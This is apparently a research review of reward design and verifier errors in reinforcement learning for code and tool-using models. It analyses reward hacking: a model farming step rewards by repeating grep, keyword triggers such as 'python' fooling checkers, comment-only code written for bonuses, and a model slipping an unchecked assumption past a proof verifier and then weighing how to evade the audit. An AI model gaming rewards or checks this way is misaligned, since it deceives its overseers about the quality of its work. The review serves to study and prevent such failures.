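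The most damaging case comes from software repair. In *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) gave a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model a small reward for each well-formed action, successful tool call and suitable choice of tool. These rewards could add up to 0.4 per step. The model also received −2 for submitting no patch, −1 for an empty patch, 0 for a patch that failed its tests, and 10 for a working patch.

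A model that makes 15 good steps and never submits earns 15 × 0.4 − 2 = 4 under this scheme. One that submits a failing patch after five good steps earns 2. A working patch would earn far more, but the model almost never produced one. It learned to repeat `grep`, a harmless text search, until it ran out of turns. After 100 training steps, the share of rollouts that submitted anything had fallen from 47.6 to 1.4 percent, while total reward had kept rising.

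The evidence on penalties is weaker. Li and colleagues only hypothesize that TORL's deduction pushed the model towards overly simple code. A model could also avoid the deduction by writing no code at all, but none of these studies documents a model doing so. Even so, *ReTool* and *rStar2-Agent* reward only the outcome, partly to avoid such effects.

Tool-R1 rewards the share of code blocks that run, so a model could also reduce the penalty for a crash by adding trivial blocks. If one of two blocks crashes, the reward for running drops by 0.15. Adding eight trivial blocks that run would reduce that drop to 0.03. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues do not report their models doing this, and their limit of ten steps per rollout would restrict it.

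### Paying only when the outcome is good enough

Sun and colleagues addressed this by giving the model step rewards only if the final result reaches a threshold, so it can't make up for a missing patch by searching. The share of rollouts that submitted something then rose to 93.8 percent after 75 steps, but fell to 80.6 percent after 100.

This prevented the collapse, but the model solved only 0.2 percent of the issues after training, the same as before. At step 75, only 22.4 percent of rollouts had changed any code before submitting, so most submissions were empty. The rewards explain this well enough, because an empty patch is penalized 1 point less than no patch.

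The gate's condition affects how often the model submits a patch. When the gate let every rollout through, submissions eventually fell to zero. When it required a working patch, submissions rose more slowly than when it accepted any submission. The paper is inconsistent about the main setting, because its formula closes the gate for a patch that fails its tests, while its text closes it only for a missing or empty one. Anyone copying the method would have to choose between the two, and with a model this weak, the formula's version would almost never reward steps.

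Gating a bonus on a correct answer also can't stop a model from adding useless code to answers it gets right. The bonus that led to comment-only code was gated this way, but the model had seen the answer in the image and added the useless block anyway. Gating keeps a model from giving up correct answers to collect process rewards, but the process reward still has to measure something useful.

### Paying for tests instead of execution

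VeRPO rewards programs for passing individual tests, so a program that runs but passes none gets no partial credit. The simplest version of this idea rewards the share of tests passed, but many tests are easy enough for a wrong program to pass.

Wang, Wu and colleagues therefore give each test a weight that depends on ρ, the share of the group's attempts that pass it:

weight = exp(−2ρ)

They then divide each weight by a measure of how many other tests have a similar pass rate, so that many easy tests can't outweigh a single hard one. Suppose nine tests have a pass rate of 90 percent and one has a rate of 10 percent. A program that passes only the nine easy tests would get 90 percent of the maximum if the reward were simply the share of tests passed. The weights alone reduce that to about 65 percent, and the correction for similar tests reduces it further to about 17 percent. A separate reward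 for passing the whole suite keeps full correctness as the main goal.

This lowered the share of uninformative groups to below 25 percent. Some of that drop may have come from groups in which every attempt succeeded, since VeRPO also gives a higher reward for solving a task in fewer turns. Average accuracy over six benchmarks was 3.13 percentage points higher than with a binary reward when the model could revise its programs, and 1.26 points higher when it had one attempt. Wang, Li and Cheng independently retrained VeRPO on different data and found a similar one-attempt gain of 1.3 points.

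Much of the gain seems to come from the weighting. Wang, Wu and colleagues report the same average, 51.5 percent, for the simple share of tests passed and for a binary reward for passing them all, when each was used alone. They write that the share did worse, but it was ahead on three of five benchmarks. When combined with the binary reward, the simple share averaged 53.1 percent and the weighted version 55.0.

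Any fault in the tests affects VeRPO. A test that rejects correct programs has a low pass rate, so VeRPO would treat it as hard and give it a large weight.

### More rollouts instead of more rewards

All these designs are meant to get a signal from groups that would otherwise have none. Another way is to sample more rollouts until one succeeds. On AppWorld, Pu and colleagues compared partial credit with a sparse reward for solving the task, using the large groups of their CANOPY method. The sparse reward scored 79.5 and partial credit 77.7. With one run each, the 1.8-point difference doesn't show that the sparse reward is better, but it gives no reason to add partial credit either.

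A group of 32 rollouts takes about four times as much generation as a group of eight, whereas VeRPO's calculations added less than 0.02 percent to training time. Larger groups also help only when the model has a reasonable chance of solving the task. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, a group of 32 has a 3 percent chance of containing a success.

Rewarding code for running should help most when a model starts with no correct answers, but it may not be enough. The smallest model in the Prolog study, with 0.5 billion parameters, started at zero accuracy and initially learned nothing without a worked example in the prompt, even though its reward distinguished syntax errors from wrong answers. With one example, it reached 13 percent accuracy after 1,000 training steps.

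## How much reward error training can tolerate

None of the repairs described so far removes every wrong reward, so developers need to know how many a training run can tolerate. Published answers range from very few to a great many, mostly because researchers have studied different kinds of error. Random errors mainly slow learning, but errors that depend on how the model solved the task can train it toward the wrong behavior.

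### What random errors do to the signal

Suppose the verifier rewards a share a of incorrect rollouts (its false-positive rate) and rejects a share b of correct ones (its false-negative rate), and these rates stay the same whatever the rollout looks like. Let r* be the reward a rollout deserves, either 1 or 0. A correct rollout then earns 1 − b on average and an incorrect one earns a. One formula covers both cases:

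expected reward = a + (1 − a − b) × r*

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. Every rollout's expected reward contains the same a, so the subtraction removes it. What remains is the signal a perfect verifier would give, multiplied by

J = 1 − a − b

J, known in statistics as Youden's index, is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness.

With a = 0.05 and b = 0.30, correct rollouts earn 0.70 on average, incorrect ones earn 0.05, and J is 0.65. If half the group is correct, the mean reward is 0.375. On average, correct rollouts score 0.325 above that mean and incorrect ones 0.325 below it, compared with 0.5 without reward errors, so training still favors correct rollouts, but less strongly.

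Dividing by the standard deviation, σ, changes its size again. In a large group, the average advantage of correct rollouts exceeds that of incorrect ones by J / σ. Here the gap is 0.65 / 0.484, or about 1.34, compared with 2 for a perfect verifier.

### Learning above zero, unlearning below it

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used this gap to work out how the share p of incorrect rollouts on a task changes during training. In its simplest form, their result is

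rate of change of p = −η × (J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is positive, incorrect rollouts die out, and if it is negative, they take over. A smaller positive J only makes learning slower. At J = 0.5, for example, training needs roughly twice as many steps. Rad and colleagues sum this up as "rate, not fate".

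They tested the prediction on a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and about 10,000 Python problems. They treated the unit tests' verdicts as the truth and flipped them at random with chosen probabilities. Before training, the model solved about 12.8 percent of the validation problems at the first attempt. After 1,410 steps, averaged over five runs, the results were:

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved |
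|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.2% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |

The model learned when J was positive, hardly changed at zero and lost almost all its ability when J was slightly negative.

A checker's overall J is negative only if its two error rates add up to more than 1, which would make it a very bad checker. J can more easily be negative on a single task. The faulty date checker described earlier produced a test that fails every correct program but can pass programs with the same bug. On that task, b is 1 and J is −a, regardless of the average over all tasks.

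The two rows with J = 0.3 show that false positives do more damage than false negatives in this experiment. The standard deviation may explain why. On a problem that the model solves 13 percent of the time, with groups of eight, the average gap between correct and incorrect rollouts is about 0.75 if all the errors are false negatives and 0.60 if they are all false positives. False positives therefore do more damage on hard problems, but the order reverses on easy ones, such as a problem that the model solves 90 percent of the time.

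Rad and colleagues' formula for late training is consistent with this. The remaining error eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t² without false negatives, where t is training time, but only in proportion to 1/t with them. Their general warning that false positives are especially dangerous therefore applies more to a model that still fails most of its tasks than to one that has nearly mastered them.

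### Whether more training closes the gap

All the noisy runs in the table ended below the clean one. The theory predicts that they would eventually catch up, but two passes through the data were too few to show it, and Rad and colleagues leave the question open.

*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tried to close the accuracy gap with more computation, by increasing the number of rollouts per problem. It trained Qwen models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The gap persisted, and each increase helped less than the last. False negatives hurt more than false positives, as one might expect on easier problems. The experiment added rollouts per step rather than more steps, so it doesn't directly refute the prediction about training time.

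There is also a theoretical reason why the gap may never close. Rad and colleagues left out the common penalty for drifting too far from an earlier version of the model. With that penalty, training settles where it balances the reward. A weaker reward signal leaves the model closer to the earlier version, so a lower J means lower final accuracy as well as slower learning. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) also derives a worse end point under random errors. According to Gupta and Joshi, its experiments used such a penalty and lost between 0.2 and 30.7 percentage points, depending strongly on the model. Part of that loss may have come from training without the usual cap on step size.

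### Errors shared by a whole group

Errors can also affect a whole group of rollouts at once. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on MBPP, with the share of tests passed as the reward. In their main experiment, they reversed every test result for every rollout in randomly chosen groups, making a new random choice each time a task came up.

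Reversing a whole group turns every advantage A into −A. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is

(1 − p) × A + p × (−A) = (1 − 2p) × A

This is the formula for J again, with both error rates equal to p. Averaged over two late checkpoints, the model's score was within 1 percentage point of the clean result of 0.890 at every error rate tested up to 20 percent, and 2 points below it at 30 percent. At 40 percent, the best score fell by 8 points. The title overstates the evidence, since there were only 90 validation problems and the 95 percent interval at a 20 percent error rate runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

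The same number of errors did more harm when they struck single rollouts. At a rate of 10 percent, the best scores were:

| What the researchers reversed | Best score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 |
| All tests, for the whole group | 0.891 |
| One test at a time, for the whole group | 0.893 |
| All tests, for single rollouts | 0.864 |
| Single test results | 0.854 |

Most of these settings had only two runs, but a 9-billion-parameter GLM model showed a similar pattern.

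Groups in which every rollout is correct may explain part of the difference. Reversing all the rewards in such a group leaves them equal, so there is still no update. Reversing only one creates a false contrast, and the update heavily penalises that rollout although it is as good as the others. Plesner and colleagues used groups of 16. With a 10 percent chance of reversal for each rollout, about four in five all-correct groups of that size would contain at least one false zero. These contrasts favour no particular behaviour, so they should average out, but they make each update less reliable.

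Real faults seldom resemble the milder condition. A sandbox fault or an unusual answer format typically affects only some rollouts in a group. Errors that affect a whole group, such as a wrong reference answer, usually recur whenever the task comes up, and Plesner and colleagues did not test persistent errors.

In one experiment, language models judged programs by predicting whether each test would pass, instead of running the tests. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model's best score was 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it reached only 0.704 and later fell to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave it kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90 percent of correct programs, but the smaller one accepted more incorrect programs. With only one run per judge, the comparison can't isolate the cause.

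### When errors follow the method

The derivation of J assumes that the chance of an error depends only on whether the rollout is correct. Code execution failures break this assumption because they can affect only rollouts that use code.

Suppose a model uses code in half its rollouts and only written reasoning in the other half. Its code solutions are right 60 percent of the time and its text-only solutions 50 percent. The verifier never accepts a wrong answer, but 30 percent of the correct code solutions get zero reward because the sandbox loses their output or the verifier can't read it.

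| | Code | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 60% | 50% |
| Average reward | 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Distance from the mean of 0.46 | −0.04 | +0.04 |

With correct verdicts, code would lie 0.05 above the mean. Instead it lies below, and training moves the model away from its better method.

This problem doesn't show up in J. The verifier wrongly rejects 9 of every 55 correct solutions, so b is about 0.16 and J is 0.84, which looks good. Once the model uses code in only a tenth of its rollouts, J has risen from 0.84 to 0.96 and the average reward from 0.46 to 0.49, even though true accuracy has fallen from 55 to 51 percent.

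The closer the two methods are in accuracy, the smaller the verifier error needed to reverse the preference between them. Here, code solutions are right 60 percent of the time and text-only solutions 50 percent, so code earns less reward on average if the verifier rejects more than one in six correct code solutions (1 − 0.50/0.60). If text-only solutions were right 57 percent of the time, that threshold would drop to one in twenty.

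The arithmetic is the same when the zeros come from the model's own tool errors, such as missing print statements. Those zeros are correct, because the model delivered no result, and code does succeed only 42 percent of the time. But if the model stopped using code, it would give up a method that would be better once it learned to print its answers. The update discourages both the missing prints and the use of code, so whether the model keeps using code depends on which changes first. The model trained with ReTool learned to correct its code, which shows that a model can fix such errors without abandoning code. Faults in the sandbox or checker are worse, because the model often can't avoid them except by not using code.

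### Errors a model can learn to trigger

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic ones, which depend on the content of the task or the response. A model can't influence when a random error occurs, but it may learn to avoid a systematic false negative or to trigger a systematic false positive. A systematic false positive is exploitable only if the model can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it, which may not happen if the trigger is one obscure bug that a test accepts.

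To compare these cases, Egashira and colleagues used sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which can be checked perfectly. They then added artificial errors to the checker, one at a time. They trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model and a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model for 500 steps, without tools. With a perfect checker, accuracy rose from roughly 20 to 90 percent.

| Error added to the checker | Effect on training |
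|---|---|
| Random errors in one direction, at 20 or 50 percent | Slower, with a similar final result in most cases |
| Rejects correct answers in a common LaTeX format | Slower, with a similar final result |
| Rejects correct answers written in English | Much slower |
| Accepts answers that are close to the right number | Accuracy stalls |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | Accuracy stalls |
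| Accepts any response containing "python" | Accuracy collapses |

When the checker rejected English, the Qwen model avoided the false negatives by switching to Chinese, and the OLMo model did so by inserting repetitive English words that confused the language detector. This did them little harm because the language of an answer doesn't affect the sum. In the constructed case above, however, the model avoids false negatives by giving up its better method. A systematic false negative is therefore harmless only if the model can do without whatever triggers it.

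The two keywords had very different effects even though the checker treated them the same way. The "Certainly" model put the word at the start and then mostly reasoned correctly. The "python" model began to write Python-like code followed by an invented output block. For the sum above, one response gave an invented output of −33.0534, although the answer is 79.637. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3 percent with "Certainly" and 0.6 percent with "python", compared with 85.6 percent with the clean checker.

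J cannot account for the collapse. A checker that accepts every response containing the keyword still accepts every correct response, so J can fall to zero but not below it. If the outcome depended only on J, accuracy would at worst have stopped improving.

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with a measure called conditional advantage. They compute each response's advantage from the true verdicts and average it over the responses that contain the trigger. If four responses in a group of eight are correct, and three contain "python" of which only one is correct, the conditional advantage is (1 − 1 − 1) / 3, or about −0.33. They then repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases as triggers:

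| | Conditional advantage positive | Conditional advantage negative |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger common at the start | Accuracy stalls | Accuracy collapses |
| Trigger rare at the start | The trigger can still spread, and accuracy stalls | The trigger dies out |

A bonus for running code is this kind of trigger, because a model can earn it without answering correctly. The "python" result suggests that the bonus is most dangerous when the model already writes a lot of code but writes it badly.

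The checker's error rate before training was a poor predictor of the training results. In another test, the checker accepted numbers within a certain distance above or below the right answer. Egashira and colleagues then changed it to accept near misses only above the answer or only below it. The new checker made fewer errors at first but led to worse results, apparently because the model learned to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

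Using a perfect checker at every tenth training step largely fixed the stalling, but preventing a collapse required using it at every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

### Leaky tests in an ordinary training run

Egashira and colleagues designed the errors they studied, so their results don't show how harmful the false positives in existing test suites are. Zhang tested this with the same 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model as before and chose the main analyses in advance. Zhang rewarded one set of runs using MBPP's original tests and the other using only the extra tests. Both sets used the same tasks, the same five random seeds and 400 training steps.

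The original tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward than the extra tests. On held-out problems, which Zhang always scored with the extra tests, the models trained on the original tests scored only 0.20 points lower. The 90 percent interval runs from 0.42 points ahead to 0.74 points behind. The gap also stayed within Zhang's limit of 1.5 points for a deepseek-coder model and a Llama model of about the same size.

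This result doesn't rule out harm from weak tests. Training improved held-out MBPP scores by only 2.3 to 2.9 points with either set of tests, so there was little improvement for weak tests to reduce. The interval allows a gap of 0.74 points, which would be more than a quarter of that improvement.

The result suggests that the model was not learning to exploit the tests. False positives made up about 15 percent of each task's rewarded rollouts on average, and this share hardly changed during training or when training continued to 800 steps. The models already produced most of the characteristic wrong outputs before training. On the task with the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different from one another, so the model had not settled on a single exploit.

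One likely reason is that "python" earned a reward on every sum, whereas a weak test accepts a particular mistake on a particular task. Correct and incorrect programs that pass the same tests also get the same reward, so the update does not favor the incorrect ones unless every passing program in the group is wrong. This was true of about 12 percent of the groups with at least one pass, and in those groups all the positive advantage went to wrong programs.

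A larger model or a longer run might still find something to exploit. To check for weak tests before training, Zhang needed only 16 attempts per task from the untrained model. Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of the false positives.

### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows a and b, the formula for the expected reward can be turned around. The corrected reward is

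(observed reward − a) / (1 − a − b)

With a = 0.05 and b = 0.30, an observed 1 becomes about 1.46 and an observed 0 becomes about −0.08. Correct rollouts average 0.70 × 1.46 − 0.30 × 0.08 = 1 and incorrect ones average 0, the same rewards they would get without errors.

This is the backward correction. *Audit-First VAPO* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) credits a version of it to Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025). *Noise-corrected GRPO* also estimates how often rewards flip and removes the resulting bias. The correction must come after the division by the standard deviation, because that division would otherwise cancel it. Dividing by a small J magnifies chance variation along with the signal.

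If J is the same for every task, the correction mostly makes the updates larger. Egashira and colleagues describe Cai and colleagues' correction as effectively a change of learning rate. It can do more when error rates differ between tasks, because it restores the balance between the tasks.

A forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, b. Suppose each accepted rollout gets a weight of b and each rejected one a weight of −(1 − b). Correct rollouts then average (1 − b) × b − b × (1 − b) = 0, and incorrect ones average −J. On average, the update makes incorrect rollouts less likely and leaves correct ones alone, whatever the false-positive rate a is. Developers can estimate b during training by having a second verifier recheck about a tenth of the rejected answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, this raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when they had added format-dependent false negatives,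 but corrections of this kind gained only 1.2 to 2.8 points over an ordinary rule-based checker.

Neither correction repairs the constructed case if it uses an average error rate. With a = 0 and b = 0.16, the backward correction raises the average reward for code from 0.42 to 0.50 and for text from 0.50 to 0.60, so text still earns more, by a slightly larger margin. Using a separate rate for each method would restore the true values of 0.60 for code and 0.50 for text, but the developer would first need to know that the errors follow the use of code. Xin similarly points out that a correction needs only rates, while predicting the effect of systematic errors requires knowing their pattern. If the model can exploit an error, the error rate also changes as the model learns.

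Hu and colleagues conclude that making an update smaller can't correct its direction if it points the wrong way. Their system accepts a verifier's verdict, uses a second verifier or skips the update. With an 800-million-parameter model on GSM8K, it accepted about 41 percent of proposed updates, and 7 percent of those pointed the wrong way. Randomly chosen updates, equal in number and size, pointed the wrong way 2.6 percentage points more often. The system's limits on such errors hold only for the model and verifier it was calibrated on, so it needs new labelled data whenever either changes.

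*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* relies on rejections and treats accepted rollouts as unproven. This approach suits software tests, since the public tests it examined caught 82 to 91 percent of wrong programs. It is much less suited to an unreliable sandbox, where the rejections are the less reliable verdicts.

### How an imperfect verifier can be good enough

Differences in the type of error explain most of the apparent contradictions. Plesner and colleagues studied random errors, whereas *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaced reference answers with the model's own wrong answers, which rewards mistakes the model already tends to make. Gupta and Joshi report that this kind of error lowered scores by 1.5 points on average when a tenth of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 when all of them were. The forward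 correction failed even with the true error rates.

| Kind of error | Usual effect | Does a correction with average rates help? |
|---|---|---|
| Random, with J above 0 | Slower learning, sometimes a lower final score | Yes, modestly |
| False negatives the model can easily avoid | A delay while it learns to avoid them | Yes, in one test |
| False negatives tied to a better method | The model may abandon the method | No |
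| Wrong rewards tied to particular tasks | From no measurable loss to a gradual decline | No, in the one test with wrong reference answers |
| Exploitable false positives | Stalling or collapse | Untested |

The third row rests on arithmetic, because none of these experiments trained a model with errors confined to rollouts that use code.

The evidence for tolerance also comes mostly from one family of models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used Qwen. In one of them, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with the rewards reversed for 40 percent of the questions. It scored 72.0 percent on MATH-500, compared with 75.9 percent when trained without errors. A Llama model of similar size collapsed when the rewards were reversed for 30 percent of the questions, although J was still 0.4.

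Qwen models can improve even when the reward contains no information. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B random rewards, for which J is zero, and its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for true rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. Researchers still dispute the cause, but some suspect that the Qwen model had seen the benchmark before. Given the first 60 percent of each problem, it completed 54.6 percent of them, while a Llama model completed 3.8 percent. A result on that benchmark may therefore be a poor guide to how much error another model would tolerate.

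Some of the findings on systematic errors have broader support, since Egashira and colleagues also used an OLMo model and Zhang repeated the main measurements on two other model families. But both studies used models with at most 7 billion parameters, on short tasks without tools. A developer training a tool-using model would learn more from measuring false negatives separately for rollouts with and without code, at the start of training and again later, than from any general limit on J.

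## Separating the verifier from the generator

Many developers try to make rewards more reliable by separating the verifier from the generator, the model whose work it judges. They often call this decoupling, a word that covers three different arrangements:

- Isolation: the check runs where the generator cannot change it or its result.
- A separate judge: a different model or program gives the verdict.
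- Step scoring: intermediate work gets its own score, apart from the score for the final answer.

A training system can have isolation, a separate judge, or step scores without the other two. If it uses a second copy of the generator to grade a rollout and stores the grade on a server that the rollout cannot reach, it has isolation but no separate judge. A test program that runs inside the generator's own sandbox is a separate judge without isolation, and a generator with write access can edit the tests. A model that grades each line of its own work as it writes produces step scores without isolation or a separate judge.

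### A score the model cannot write to

*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* trains models to write programs and proofs that the programs are correct. A program verifier checks the proof against a specification, a formal statement of what the program must do for every input.

Suppose a function searches a list for x and returns a position i. Its specification requires that i is either a position holding x or the length of the list, and that no earlier position holds x. The verifier turns the code and specification into separate statements to prove, called proof obligations. For loops, it usually also needs annotations from the model, such as the claim that on every pass, no position before i holds x.

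Training works like this:

1. The environment stores the specification and counts its proof obligations before the model writes anything.
2. On each of up to 20 turns, the model takes one action. It can run the verifier, run the program, audit its own work for forbidden changes, submit, or ask for help with the proof.
3. The environment carries out the action in a sandbox and records the verifier's output.
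4. After a submission, the audit compares the program's specification with the stored one. It also looks for statements that tell the verifier to accept something without proof.
5. The environment computes the score from its own record and keeps the best submission.

The model can therefore consult the verifier freely but cannot alter the record. Writing that its program has passed gains it nothing.

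An incomplete proof earns a weighted share of the obligations. When the task is to write the program, guarantees about its result (postconditions) have a weight of 1.0 and conditions on its inputs (preconditions) have a weight of 0.5. If there are two postconditions and one precondition, and the verifier can't prove one postcondition, the score is

(1.0 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) / 1.5 ≈ 0.67

A large bonus and several penalties then put the possible outcomes in this order:

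| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Fully verified | 2 to 3 |
| Honest but incomplete proof | 0 to 1 |
| Altered specification | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing submitted | −1.5 |
| Assumes what it should prove | −2 or less |

(The printed formula withholds the bonus only when the proof is dishonest. An implementation must also withhold it when the specification has changed, as the paper's text explains.)

The audit is necessary because isolating the verifier stops the model from tampering with the recorded result, but not from changing what the verifier checks. In one episode, the specification was impossible to satisfy, so the model added an unchecked assumption, and the verifier reported every obligation as proved. The audit turned the bonus into a penalty, and on the next turn the model considered whether a differently worded assumption would pass. This part of the audit searches for a list of forbidden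 constructs, so it would miss any that aren't on the list.

Training a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model with partial credit raised the share of unseen programs that verified from 66.1 to 93.5 percent on DafnyBench, a collection of small programs with specifications. Training with a pass-or-fail reward reached only 71.0 percent. Both rewards used the same isolated environment, so the comparison measures the benefit of partial credit, not isolation. Both trained models' scores are somewhat inflated because they come from the checkpoints that did best on the test programs.

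### Judges that write their own code

Simple answer checkers often fail because they compare two expressions without working them out. Feng, An and colleagues (2025), in *CoSineVerifier*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model that can calculate before it judges:

1. It reads the question, the generator's answer and a reference answer.
2. It decides whether the comparison needs a calculation.
3. If so, it writes Python or calls a unit converter, and a sandbox returns the output.
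4. It gives its verdict.

The verifier learned partly through reinforcement learning. It earned 1 for a correct verdict, plus 0.5 if it had also used a tool, and lost 0.5 for a wrong verdict reached without one. Among verdicts that used a tool, accuracy rose from 76.9 to 90.0 percent during this stage, so giving the judge an interpreter was not enough by itself. A correct verdict earned the bonus whether or not the tool call was useful, and the same weakness produced comment-only code in the CodeDance experiments. But verdicts averaged only 95 tokens, so the model can't have been adding much useless code.

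On the harder version of VerifyBench, a test of answer checking, CoSineVerifier was right 91.9 percent of the time, compared with 88.7 percent for OpenAI's much larger 2025 model, o3. Feng and colleagues used CoSineVerifier as the reward for training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics. The trained model outscored models trained with other verifiers by 1.7 to 6.6 percentage points on AIME 2024 and by 1.8 to 6.0 points on AIME 2025.

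CoSineVerifier needs a reference answer. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentV-RL*, tried to judge mathematical solutions without one. Their verifier checks each solution in two directions:

1. A forward checker plans which steps to examine, working from the problem to the conclusion. A backward checker starts from the conclusion and lists what must be true for it to hold.
2. Each checker works through its own list and can run Python up to three times.
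3. Each one ends with "True" or "False", and the probability it gives to "True" serves as its confidence.
4. The system averages the two confidences and selects the solution with the highest average.

A single 4-billion-parameter Qwen model plays both roles. Given 128 solutions to each MATH-500 problem, all written by a 7-billion-parameter model, it picked a correct one 79.0 percent of the time. The same Qwen model scored 72.4 percent without the procedure or the training, and a 70-billion-parameter reward model scored 55.4 percent.

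Running code contributed only 1.6 points of this 6.6-point gain. Without Python, the verifier still reached 77.4 percent, so the other 5.0 points came from planning, checking and training. Python contributed more on Gaokao2023, a set of Chinese university entrance questions, where it accounted for 2.3 of the 5.5 points gained.

Zhang and colleagues used this verifier to select and revise answers but never to train a generator. It judged only 70.9 percent of programming solutions correctly. That may be accurate enough for choosing between solutions, but using its verdicts as a reward would introduce many errors into every training step.

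A language model can also write the checks in advance. *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) had a model propose small sets of Python functions and tested them on outputs already labelled correct or incorrect. The model then read examples of the mistakes and edited the functions. After 20 rounds, the system kept the best set, which never had more than six functions. When GPT-5.4 wrote the checks for programming problems, their F1 score rose from 47.4 to 79.6.

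That figure is probably too high for new problems, because the system chose and scored the functions on the same labelled outputs. The functions also can't execute the programs they judge. Although they are ordinary code, they depend on a language model to extract the final answer, the equations and other details they examine. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggest using such checks as a training reward but did not try it.

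### Checking equations, citations and code versions

Xu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning*, score intermediate work separately from the answer. An extractor finds items that a fixed rule can check and notes which step each one came from. The rules then give each item a score between 0 and 1:

| Subject | What the rules check |
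|---|---|
| Questions answered by searching | The cited passage contains the quoted sentence, and the model's claim matches its next search or its answer |
| Programming | The test record belongs to the submitted version, and rerunning the tests gives the same results |
| Images | The part of the image that the model examined can be reproduced, and its claim matches its answer |
| Mathematics | The numerical equations are true |

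The module passes on only step numbers and weighted scores, which add up to at most 1 for each rollout. The training program combines them with the outcome reward:

reward = w × outcome + (1 − w) × process

For the first 50 updates, w is 1, so only the answer counts. After that, the system picks a random w between 0 and 1 for each group. The training program works the same way wherever the scores come from, so developers can replace the rules for one subject without changing anything else.

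One of the paper's examples shows how narrow these checks are. The problem concerns sequences of whole numbers that start at 4, increase by a constant step, and contain both 24 and 34. It asks for the sum of their tenth terms. The step must divide both 20 and 30, so it can be 1, 2, 5 or 10. The model writes

1 + 2 + 5 + 10 = 18

4 × 4 + 9 × 18 = 178

and both equations pass. Now suppose that the model had overlooked the step of 2. It would have written 1 + 5 + 10 = 16 and 3 × 4 + 9 × 16 = 156. Both equations are true, so the rollout would still earn full marks for its process, although the answer is wrong because of a reasoning error.

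Step scores should therefore work badly alone, and they did. Xu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents:

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 46.8% |
| Process only, checked against evidence labelled by people | 47.3% |
| Outcome only | 57.7% |
| Outcome and a language model's judgement of the steps | 58.3% |
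| Outcome and the fixed rules | 60.2% |
| Outcome and evidence labelled by people | 61.4% |

With the fixed rules, the LiveCodeBench score rose less, from 48.0 to 49.6 percent. The AIME 2025 score rose from 33.3 to 40.0 percent, which is two more problems out of 30. The listed settings include only one random seed, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

Two features of the design could cause trouble on longer tasks. First, the model keeps its process reward even if it never submits a valid answer, much as in the software-repair experiment where a model learned to search endlessly. The cap of 1 limits this incentive but doesn't remove it when w is small. Second, when every rollout in a group is correct, only the process scores differ, and even a slight difference produces full-sized advantages, as with the bonus for running code. Xu and colleagues see this as a useful way to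 refine correct work, but it is useful only if the rules measure something that matters.

### One model that writes and tests

The strongest objection to a separate verifier is that it is usually unavailable once the model is deployed. A programmer who asks for new software rarely has a reference solution or hidden tests. A model that has learned to test its own work can still find mistakes without them, and its testing can improve along with its programming.

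Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ReVeal*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model to do both jobs. It writes a program, then a set of tests, and an interpreter runs the tests and returns the results. The model uses these to revise both the program and the tests. There are three kinds of reward:

- The final program earns 5 times the share of the dataset's tests it passes, plus 1 if the response has the right format or minus 1 if it doesn't.
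- The first program also earns the share of tests it passes, and each revision earns its improvement on the program before it.
- Each set of tests earns the share that a known correct program passes. A test that expects the wrong output therefore earns nothing.

Turns in which the model writes tests also receive the reward for the next program, so the model benefits from tests that lead to a better revision. Turns in which it writes programs receive no reward for the tests, because otherwise it could write a trivial program that is easy to test.

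ReVeal's training allowed only three turns, but the model kept improving when it had 25. On recent LiveCodeBench problems, its success rate rose from 34.8 percent after the first turn to 38.7 percent, compared with 32.8 percent for the same base model trained to answer once. On CodeContests, another set of programming problems, ReVeal solved 33.6 percent and the model trained to answer once solved 21.0 percent. Revision fixed many incorrect programs and, in these tests, broke no correct ones.

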